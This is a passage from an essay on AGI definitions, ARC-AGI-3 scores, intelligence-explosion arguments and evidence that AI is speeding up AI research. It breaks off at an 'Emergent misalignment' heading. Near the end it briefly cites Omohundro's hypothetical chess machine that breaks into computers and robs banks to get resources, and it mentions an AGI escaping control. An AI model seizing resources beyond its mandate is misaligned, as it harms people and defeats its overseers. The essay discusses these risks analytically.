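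The weighting objection affects the definition of superintelligence least, because a machine that outperformed the best humans in every domain would rank above them whatever the weights. The phrase "virtually all" in the definition weakens this reply slightly, since a critic could put most of the weight on the few remaining domains, but the critic would have to explain why those domains matter so much. The objection also does not show that such a machine is impossible. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it much less likely than a machine with superhuman strengths and obvious gaps, but that is a prediction about engineering and does not make the definition faulty.

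### Goertzel and Bostrom compared

Bostrom still prefers to talk about superintelligence. In August 2026 the front page of his website described the birth of superintelligence as "presumably not very far off", without defining the term again. The same page introduces the old *Transhumanist FAQ* with the comment that it "feels like from another era".

Goertzel cares more about the step before superintelligence. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he and Richard Loosemore suggested that a machine just smart enough to be a general household servant might meet the bare minimum for AGI. Such a machine would not necessarily be able to work in an AGI laboratory, and it might not reach Bostrom and Müller's human level, since household service is a small part of what people do for a living.

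Bostrom and Goertzel are closer on learning than their definitions suggest. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that a capacity to learn would have to be part of the core design of any system intended to attain general intelligence, rather than added later. But this is a prediction about how engineers will build such a system, whereas Goertzel includes learning in his definition of general intelligence. Bostrom's superintelligence also has to learn in practice, because no machine could outdo the best scientists without discovering things that nobody had taught it.

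Goertzel's definition is more useful for separating narrow AI from AGI. Bostrom's definitions are easier to test and more informative about how a machine would affect people, since an employer choosing between a machine and a worker will care more about how well each does the job than about how each learned it.

| | Goertzel | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| **What is measured** | Achieving complex goals in complex environments, and generalizing to new areas | Performance compared with people, across most professions (HLMI) or nearly all fields (superintelligence) |
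| **Does human level matter?** | Only as a convenient waypoint | Yes: a typical human sets the standard for HLMI, and the best humans set it for superintelligence |
| **Is learning required?** | Yes, as part of the definition | Not explicitly, though he expects any generally intelligent machine to need it |
| **A large bundle of narrow systems** | Not an AGI as long as its set of tasks is fixed | Could count as HLMI if it did enough jobs well; could not be a superintelligence without also outdoing the best scientists |

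## What coping with unpredictable situations means and how it is tested

Goertzel requires an AGI to handle situations that its creators did not anticipate. How demanding this is depends on how new the situations must be, since almost every situation is new in some way and most machines can cope with a little novelty.

### Three grades of novelty

Suppose a company builds a household robot and trains it to cook, clean and tidy up. Once a family has bought it, the robot could encounter at least three grades of novelty:

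- **A new instance of a known task.** The robot has to wash a mug in a shape it has never seen.
- **A new combination of known tasks.** The robot can carry a full tray and can open doors, but it has never had to get a full tray through a closed door.
- **A kind of task that nobody foresaw.** The children want the robot to join a game they invented that afternoon, and they refuse to explain the rules. Nobody at the company had thought about games.

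Many narrow systems can handle new instances. AlphaFold does so whenever it predicts the structure of an unfamiliar protein, and a machine that only made coffee could do so in a stranger's kitchen. New combinations are harder, because the robot has to realise it should put the tray down first. A system with a large, fixed set of skills might still manage many of them, but Goertzel would not call it an AGI, because his definition requires the ability to handle unforeseen kinds of task.

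The robot doesn't have to succeed immediately. If it ruined the first few rounds of the game and then played well, it would still have the potential that Wang and Goertzel asked for.

The grades overlap, since joining the game is also a combination of looking, walking and picking things up. They also depend on how the designers prepared the robot. If the company had trained it on thousands of invented games, this family's game would have been just a new instance.

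### Voss, Wang and Chollet on adaptation

Voss treated generality as a degree of adaptability. He described a continuum from genetically fixed responses, through the learning of an animal such as a dog, to human learning. Generality here depends on the ability to acquire skills, so a robot that came with ten thousand recipes would be no more general than one that came with ten if neither could learn another. Voss thought adaptability required trade-offs, and that Deep Blue would not have become champion if its designers had also wanted it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose diseases. Adaptability alone leaves out speed, though, since a robot that picked up the children's game in ten minutes and one that needed ten years would both have adapted.

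Pei Wang defines intelligence as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. In his account, an intelligent system has limited memory and speed, must respond in time, and may face tasks it does not know how to do. The children's game fits this description well, because the robot doesn't know the rules and the children won't wait while it considers every possible set of them. Hutter's hypothetical program AIXI would not meet Wang's definition, because it needs unlimited computing power.

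Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson, in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, object to the usual AI method of finding one fixed procedure for a problem and applying it every time. People may handle the same problem differently on different occasions, depending on what they have learned since and what else is going on. Wang and his co-authors want machines to do the same by choosing each small step to suit the circumstances. A robot that worked this way might wash the dishes one way on a quiet evening and another way when guests are arriving.

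This is a good description of coping, but it makes testing awkward. A system that changes with every experience cannot take the same test twice, and a result describes it only as it was when tested. Wang's standard also does little to measure success. He counts his own system, NARS, as an AGI roughly because it can try to solve every problem it can represent, but a machine could do that and still solve very few of them.

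François Chollet made the idea easier to measure in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* by defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. To judge this, a tester has to consider what knowledge the system started with, how much experience it had, and how much the new tasks differ from that experience.

Chollet thinks skill alone proves little about intelligence because developers can produce it with enough training data. Two robots might play the children's game equally well, though one had already practised on a million invented games and the other had only done housework. Chollet would consider the second robot more intelligent because it had to learn much more from a few rounds, while the first may have needed to do little more than recognise a familiar kind of game. Voss had made a similar point about engineers who carefully select and format the data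 for a program. He wrote that the extra intelligence "resides in the human, not the software".

The family might not care how their robot learned to play until the following week, when the children invented something that was not a game. Chollet's measure is hard to apply in practice because prior knowledge is hard to count. A six-year-old who has never played this game has played many others, and evolution has prepared her to recognise objects and guess what people want.

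### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet responded by designing puzzles that need only the basic knowledge people share. In the first version, ARC-AGI-1 (2019), each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Scores rose sharply only in 2024, when developers let models keep learning or reasoning during the test. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, takes people about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

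ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a screen of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player is not told what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win, and has to explore, work out the rules, identify the goal and plan a way to reach it. The machine does get one hint in its instructions, which begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

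The designers left letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go" out of the games. Players need to know only basic facts, such as that objects persist, fall and bounce, and that some of them pursue goals. The first level of each game is an easy, wordless tutorial, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

A machine's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes compared with a human baseline:

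level score = (human actions / machine actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 scores 25 percent and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline, and later levels count for more than early ones. The formula penalises trying everything at random, in keeping with Chollet's emphasis on efficiency. It does not count the time the machine spends thinking between actions.

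The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games describes a group of people rather than a typical person. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered it for inclusion if at least two of them finished it. Each participant attempted only about nine games per session. The perfect human score on the first test was also a group result. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried its private puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent, and together they solved all of them.

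The designers also had to decide when two games were different enough. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions put together. This test is lenient. If each game has a 100-line solution and the two solutions share 90 lines, a combined program would need 110 lines, only 45 percent fewer than 200, so the games would count as different.

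### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Four months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent for that model on the semi-private games. The two scores came from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games.

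With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. A person playing under these conditions would have to write a note before every move and then forget everything else. With the other harness, a "provider adapter", Astra also kept its private reasoning between requests, and the system condensed older material when the conversation grew long.

OpenAI had complained about this in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement to retaining the model's reasoning and condensing old material. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that one standard set-up keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

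The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. The adapter gives a fairer comparison with people, because the human participants could remember their thoughts between moves. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

In an adapter run that scored 98.6 percent, Astra used fewer actions on 96 percent of levels than the median human who completed them, and about 52 percent fewer per level on average. Once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a human, although ARC Prize had expected machines to need far more exploration than people even when the machines succeeded.

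Actions are only one of the resources a system uses. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses. Astra learned efficiently from experience, as Chollet's definition requires, but it would do less well on a measure like Goertzel's that also penalises the use of computing power.

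Newer models have scored higher still. The standard scores below, except GPT-6 Astra's, come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The highest scores for the newer models come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Released or listed in 2026 | Standard harness | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
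| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The harness affects the ranking as well as the scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score overall.

### What a perfect score leaves out

ARC Prize said when it launched the games that a perfect score would not prove that a system was an AGI, and it repeated this after Astra's results. The games have a narrow format, rules that never involve chance, and definite goals, and nothing changes until the player acts. A household robot has to deal with a pan that keeps burning while it thinks. It also cannot undo a broken plate, and it gets no signal that the job of looking after a family is finished.

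Tests with ordinary software are messier, and Astra did less well on them. AGI Society lists OpenAI figures of 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench.

These lower scores do not show that Astra copes badly with novelty, because one early mistake can ruin a long office task even if every step is familiar, and a model's training data contains a great deal about common software. Tests with office software are messier than ARC-AGI-3 but more familiar. The robot would need to cope with mess and novelty together, so good results on both kinds of test would still leave some doubt about how it would manage in a real home.

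### Whether a published test stays novel

Once a test's format is public, developers can train for it. A company could generate a million invented games and train its robot on them. The next family's game would then be a new instance of a known task, even if the family had kept it secret.

The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened to its first two tests, whether or not the developers intended it. A model can generate puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 referred to the number 3 as green. ARC puzzles do use green for 3, but the instructions had mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code.

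The foundation changed the third test in response. It published only 25 games and kept 110 private. The private games have harder and more varied rules, which overlap little with the public ones. ARC Prize says this prevents players from memorising the games. It also keeps systems built specially for the test off its official leaderboard, because it wants to measure how models handle problems that nobody prepared them for. Chollet calls this ability "developer-aware generalization", which corresponds to the unforeseen kind of task.

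There is good evidence that special preparation can raise scores without making a system more general. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reached 99 percent on the public games without changing the models. Their harness made the models write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happened in the game. When a game went badly, they also reran it with a second model and kept the better score.

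Contestants can do well on hidden games too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 percent on the contest's leaderboard. The system kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses, and its developers did not train it on the test games. But they designed it for this contest, so they deserve some of the credit for how it coped with the unfamiliar games.

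ARC Prize's reply is convincing about memorisation but less convincing about training on similar games. ARC Prize can refuse to list a specially built harness, but it tests commercial models through their companies' servers and cannot see everything they were trained on. The rapid rise in scores during 2026 could reflect better general reasoning, practice on similar games, or both. Better memory also explains part of the rise, since OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score without retraining the model.

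Success in one test format need not carry over to the next. In ARC Prize's listed results, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55 percent on the newer ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9 percent and 72.44 percent. The two models would have looked nearly equal on ARC-AGI-2 alone, though differences between harnesses may account for some of the gap on ARC-AGI-3.

According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones. The first scores will be especially informative because companies will have had little chance to train for the format. For a fair comparison with people, the testers should let the models keep their reasoning between moves from the start.

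## Why transhumanists expect general systems to change the human future

Transhumanists expect general systems to solve problems that people have failed to solve, and then to design even smarter machines. Goertzel makes both arguments in his 2013 chapter, and there is now some evidence to test them against.

### Humanity's top priority

Goertzel first made the case in an article for the World Economic Forum's 2009 summer meeting in Dalian, China, as part of a collection on "Mankind's Top Priority". The Forum also calls this event the Annual Meeting of the New Champions, presumably meaning the leaders of China, India and other emerging markets. Goertzel wanted to question the assumption that the champions would always be human. His reasoning was roughly this:

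1. Humanity faces hard problems, for example in medicine and energy.
2. A mind with greater than human general intelligence and suitable motives would solve any such problem better than people can.
3. People could plausibly build such a mind within two or three decades.
4. Building it should therefore be humanity's top priority.

The conclusion needs more support. A future machine might be a better doctor than anyone alive, but it would not help patients who die before it is built. A government setting priorities would also need to know what its money would achieve. In 2009 AGI research was a small field with very little funding, so another million dollars might have made more difference there than in cancer research. That reason for funding AGI is much weaker in 2026, when some of the world's richest companies are competing to build it.

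The claim that such a mind would be better at any problem is also too strong, even setting aside the safety question of how to give it suitable motives. A superhuman biologist might design a malaria vaccine in an afternoon, but doctors would still have to give it to people and wait to see who fell ill. If two countries want the same river, there may be no solution that satisfies both.

Goertzel mentions another reason to hurry, which he attributes to "some circles" in the field. A young AGI that got out of control in 2013 would have needed a lot of slow-moving infrastructure and the help of many people to do great damage. Once more powerful technology is available, a young AGI might need much less help. This is an argument for building AGI early or not at all, and it gets weaker each year.

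### Proofs and storms

In 2026, general-purpose models helped to solve problems that had defeated the best people in a field. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. Because the hypothesis is true, the number of primes below any limit stays about as close to the predicted number as possible.

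On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, which develops Claude, posted a four-page note announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he released the proof only as code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, said they had full confidence in the proof, according to News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician's Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026).

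Two months earlier, OpenAI had published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. A mathematician who had been working on the problem disputes the credit.

Goertzel had no results this impressive to cite in 2013, and these support him more strongly because neither company had to build a special program for number theory or fluid flow. But Alpöge worked with Claude, so the Riemann proof shows what a mathematician and a general model can do together. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to machines. Nobody has a program that checks treaties about rivers, but a computer can check every step of a proof, so a model can make thousands of mistakes with little harm.

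A solution may also add little to people's understanding. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted on 25 November that the proof's 17 million lines still lacked a complete human explanation. Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, as well as whether it is. The lack of an explanation would matter less in medicine, where patients often benefit from drugs that nobody fully understands.

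The forecaster Michael Lowry wrote in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that Google DeepMind's specialised weather model had predicted the paths of that season's storms better than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center, by up to 30 percent at five days ahead. The model cannot prove theorems or do anything else outside its field.

Goertzel compares a general intelligence with people, but people in 2026 have narrow AI to help them. A good reply would be that a superhuman AGI could also run the hurricane model, or build a better one, so it need never do worse than people with the same tools. Even then, a narrow program would still be producing the forecast, and people did not have to wait for AGI to get it.

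### Minds joined to machines

Goertzel kept to practical uses such as medicine and energy for his Davos audience, but he thinks changes to people's inner and social lives would be at least as important. His hopes for these changes are more distinctively transhumanist. People who spent every day with machines that had no ordinary sense of self or free will might start to think of themselves differently. Later they might join their minds to such machines through brain–computer links, which Goertzel expects to be "the ultimate head trip".

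Goertzel also draws on the cybernetician Francis Heylighen, who argues that computers and communication networks are gradually combining human minds into a "global brain". Goertzel thinks a network of AGIs might become its central cortex, with humans and narrow AI programs serving as extra processing units. Many people would not want that role. The 2026 results are not evidence of whether this will happen, since a model can prove theorems without being connected to a human brain.

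### Why so few researchers worked on AGI

Goertzel had to explain why hardly anybody was trying to build AGI if it was worth so much. He used Peter Voss's 2002 estimate, which cuts the pool of AI researchers by 80 percent four times, leaving 16 of every 10,000. Voss added that nearly all of those remaining lacked the money to carry out their ideas.

Small changes to the guesses make a large difference. If each cut were 70 percent, 81 researchers would remain instead of 16. The last cut, for having the wrong theory, also depends on Voss's own opinion, and the researchers he excluded would presumably have thought his theory wrong. The estimate is still useful as a list of reasons why people avoided the field, from disbelief in general intelligence to the quicker results of specialised projects. By 2013 Goertzel thought most of the percentages had fallen considerably, and of the reasons listed,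 the shortage of money troubled him most.

He blamed the shortage mainly on the AI pioneers of the 1960s, who had promised human-level machines within a decade or less. He compared them to Ted Nelson, who tried to build something like the Web before 1970, when computers were not ready for it. He thought the field needed an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration so striking that governments and companies would invest heavily in AGI, as they had in space travel after 1957. He imagined a robot or a video game character that could talk sensibly about the things around it.

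Something like this arguably happened when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, though the chatbot had no body and could not see its surroundings. Goertzel was right that one demonstration could transform the funding, but he had hoped the demonstration would come from his own project, OpenCog.

### The intelligence explosion

Goertzel's second argument goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

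Goertzel makes a weaker assumption than Good's, supposing only that humans can build AGIs more intelligent than themselves. He infers that these AGIs will "most likely" be able to build more intelligent ones, and so on. Good defines the first machine as better than people at design, whereas Goertzel's might be more intelligent overall but no better at building AI.

Thousands of people, working over decades, developed the methods behind today's AI systems, so a machine slightly smarter than any one of them would not necessarily achieve more than all of them together. The usual reply is that a company could run thousands of copies of the machine. This is convincing if the company has enough computers, but the copies might all have the same blind spots.

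The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in 2010 that a continuing explosion also requires each gain in intelligence to bring at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first AGI is 10 percent more intelligent than its designers. If every later generation also improves by 10 percent, the fiftieth will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the designers, assuming intelligence can be measured on such a scale. But if each improvement is half the size of the previous one, the total gain will never exceed about 21 percent.

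Bostrom expresses a similar idea as a fraction in *Superintelligence*. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it, weighted by skill, divided by how hard the system is to improve. When the system itself supplies most of the effort, each improvement increases the numerator. Its intelligence then explodes unless the difficulty of improving it grows just as fast.

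Supporters of the argument disagree about the timing. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who popularised the phrase "technological singularity" for the upheaval that superhuman intelligence would bring, wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create such intelligence within thirty years. Kurzweil predicted a singularity around 2045. Chalmers allowed a few hundred years for the singularity to begin, then decades for machines to go from human level to far beyond it. Goertzel admired Chalmers's care but suspected that Kurzweil's estimate was closer, and thought the singularity could happen well before 2045.

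### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Until recently nobody could test any of this. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has now examined the question inside Anthropic, a leading AI company. Its staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure combines many benchmark scores into one index, which has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the change. It guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps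 80 percent.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Readers cannot settle the matter themselves because much of the evidence is not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying it did so to avoid helping competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump in ability and no lasting change of pace. The case for a lasting change depends on models the company had not released.

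If the estimate is right, AI must be helping researchers a great deal. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her calculation has three stages:

- **From progress to methods.** Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half. Computing power is growing no faster than before, so for overall progress to double, methods must improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
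- **From methods to work.** Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery grows only with the square root of the work. Going two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much work.
- **Ideas getting harder to find.** Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Cotra therefore raises her estimate of the necessary speed-up to about tenfold.

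This fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff that AI makes them about twelve times as productive. Such reports are weak evidence. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Newer models do appear to speed programmers up, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), but that does not make people better at judging by how much.

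An intelligence explosion requires the pace of progress to keep rising, so a doubling alone does not qualify. On Cotra's assumptions, if AI's help stayed at tenfold, progress would slow again as good ideas became scarcer. If that help instead keeps growing as the models improve, she calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement, although researchers saw "signs of life". People still do part of the work of improving AI, which Good expected machines to do by themselves.

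### Research judgement and new ideas

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from the results, a skill machines would need to take over that remaining work. It gave models eight AI research tasks, such as choosing data for training a language model. Each model only proposed experiments, and the same separate AI always wrote the code and ran them. Human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard.

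The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing time as the human experts to reach comparable results. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate its advantage at 2.3 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost an average of $282 per attempt, against $9,123 for a human. Since December 2025 the leading models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months, compared with every fourteen months before that.

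Models have become much faster at finding good solutions, but the quality of their final results has improved less dramatically. Measured against the experts' scores, it has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Speed and quality both matter for an intelligence explosion, because a laboratory that saves time on each experiment can run more of them, but it may eventually need better ideas than its old methods can supply.

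Jaffe and Sherburn looked for such ideas by having a model classify 540 of the solutions that AI systems had submitted. None contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the human solutions. About 72 percent of them combined existing methods, 20 percent only tuned a known recipe and 8 percent changed the structure of an existing method. The tasks may not have required invention, so the result is weak evidence about whether AI could invent something if it had to.

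The models were also worse than the best humans at telling a real improvement from a lucky run. In real research, the scoring rule is often unknown. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. TasteVal also does not test whether a model can choose a worthwhile problem, because it supplies the problem.

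*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had researchers compare pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with their verdicts 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for human researchers. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to write proposals based on the literature up to 2025, then compared the proposals with research published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the research but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

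Both tests give higher scores for agreement with human researchers, so a brilliant proposal that no human would have written or liked would score badly. But choosing problems well is probably harder for models than designing experiments, and an intelligence explosion that depended on this skill might start later than we would expect from TasteVal's three-month doubling time.

### A surge instead of an explosion

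Max More, who brought the Extropians together, doubted that there would be a singularity. According to Goertzel, he expected a fairly gradual "surge", or a series of surges at different times in different technologies.

The evidence from 2026 fits this quite well. Doubled progress at one company is a surge, and the steady improvement in TasteVal's final results looks closer to More's picture than to Good's. Different fields are also moving at different speeds. Medicine would lag behind mathematics even if the same machine were equally good at both, because a new drug needs years of trials, while a proof can be certified in a day.

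A surge and an explosion would look much the same at the beginning, though, and More's view is closer to some versions of the explosion than it sounds, since Chalmers's version lasts for decades. AI research could also speed up suddenly while the rest of the world changed slowly, because an AI company can adopt a better training method at once, while hospitals have to retrain staff and power companies have to build infrastructure. People outside the industry would then experience a surge, at least at first, even if the researchers inside it experienced an explosion.

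### Explosions without a general agent

Goertzel's argument begins with a machine more generally intelligent than people, but Bostrom allows for a narrower start. In *Superintelligence* he describes a system that is exceptionally good at improving AI and uses this skill to acquire the skills it lacks. Such a system might begin with no social skills or knowledge of medicine. It would be narrow AI by most definitions, but it could turn itself into a superintelligence or build one.

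METR's assessment makes this more plausible, since it mainly measured progress on well-specified tasks at a company whose models are especially good at writing code. But AI research also includes mathematics, designing experiments and guessing which unfamiliar idea is worth a month's work. A system that could do all of it without people would have to cope with problems its creators had not foreseen, so it would already have much of what Goertzel means by generality. A narrower system could start the process if people did the work it couldn't.

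The engineer Eric Drexler inspired much of the early transhumanist interest in nanotechnology with his writing on molecular assemblers. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written at Bostrom's institute, he argued that many specialised AI services could together supply every ability people expect from a superintelligence. One service might translate, another might design circuits, and others would develop and test new services. AI could then improve AI faster and faster, without anyone building a single general agent that pursues its own goals.

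Whether this avoids AGI depends on the definition. Goertzel would not count a fixed collection of services as AGI, because its scope would be closed. Drexler's collection can develop new services for tasks nobody had foreseen, so by Goertzel's standard the collection as a whole is generally intelligent, whether or not its parts are. Drexler makes a strong case that general intelligence need not be a single agent, but he does not show that the world could get the same benefits without generality.

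In a small test within TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn compared Claude Opus 4.8 doing a whole research task alone with one copy of the model planning and another writing the code. The two arrangements did about equally well, at 0.80 and 0.84 times the experts' efficiency, but dividing the work cost nearly twice as much. This suggests, as Drexler would expect, that separate roles need not reduce performance. Companies might still prefer a single agent because it is cheaper and needs less organising. Because the same general model filled both roles, the experiment does not show that specialised services would have done as well.

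### The charge that AGI is an ideological project

Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres object to the pursuit of AGI. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they argue that it grew out of transhumanism and six related movements, and that these inherited their central aim, improving the human species, from early twentieth-century eugenics. "TESCREAL" is an acronym of the seven names. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres think eugenic ways of ranking people persist in talk of superior intelligence, and that the race for AGI concentrates power and harms people who are already badly off. They want researchers to build systems with a well-defined purpose, which engineers can test for safety.

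Defenders of the movements have replied that the seven do not belong together. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, writing for the transhumanist Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in 2023, compared an earlier version of the argument to a conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible beliefs. Ozy Brennan made a similar complaint in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), published in a magazine with ties to effective altruism, one of the seven, and also accused Torres of taking philosophers' thought experiments out of context. Both replies come from inside the movements under attack, but their members do disagree, as Goertzel and Bostrom do about how dangerous AGI would be.

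Eugenics is only part of the history. Mark Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a warning about war, and Goertzel knew AGI researchers he considered very solid who had no connection to transhumanism. An idea's origins also cannot show that it is false. Huxley's beliefs about heredity, for example, have no bearing on whether AI is doubling the pace of research at Anthropic.

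Gebru and Torres have a stronger argument about who gets to set humanity's priorities. Goertzel proposed his at a meeting of politicians, chief executives and philanthropists, and most of the people whose lives AGI would transform were not there to disagree. Gebru and Torres also prefer systems with a defined purpose. DeepMind's hurricane model fits this preference, and it already gives people on the coast better warnings. But general models were needed to help settle the Riemann hypothesis, and building only well-scoped systems would mean giving up results like that or waiting longer for them.

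## The argument that general systems are harder to make safe

A decade before Gebru and Torres called for systems that engineers can test, Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued in their paper on AI ethics that making a general system safe is a different kind of problem from making a narrow one safe. Their argument starts from what designers can foresee and doesn't assume that the machine is hostile or cleverer than people.

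### From the toaster to Deep Blue

A toaster's designer imagines bread inside the machine and works out how the bread will react to the heating element. The designers of a nuclear reactor imagine valves failing and the core getting hotter, and they build the reactor so that these events don't become a catastrophe. The toaster has no representation of its purpose. If somebody puts a cloth in it, it heats the cloth as it would bread, and the cloth may catch fire.

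Deep Blue's programmers could not work this way because chess has far too many positions for anyone to prepare a move for each. A machine that only repeated its programmers' ideas of a good move also could not have beaten Kasparov. They had to give up predicting Deep Blue's individual moves, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky call its local behaviour, but they could still predict a distant consequence, that its moves would tend to lead to a win.

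A general system would act in contexts that neither its designers nor its users had imagined, so nobody could list the safe actions in advance. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare this with the millions of things people do to feed themselves, which have little in common except that they provide food. The designers would have to specify good behaviour by its results, such as "X such that the consequence of X is not harmful to humans". This works only if the system, unlike a toaster, can predict the results of its own actions.

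Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that engineers would have to verify what the system is trying to do, because they could not check its behaviour in every situation. They admit that this puts the engineers in an awkward position, like that of someone who builds an aeroplane without knowing whether it will flap its wings or fill itself with helium, yet assures everyone that the design is very safe. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky doubt that any other guarantee is possible.

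By this account, though, designers can predict the local behaviour of a toaster but not of Deep Blue, which is also a narrow system. Deep Blue was safe because it could only choose chess moves and its programmers could define winning exactly. A general system has neither advantage. *Risks of general artificial intelligence* cites the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's warning that a machine built to win at chess might break into computers and rob banks to get more resources. Such a machine would have a narrow goal but need much more general abilities than Deep Blue had.

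### Emergent misalignment

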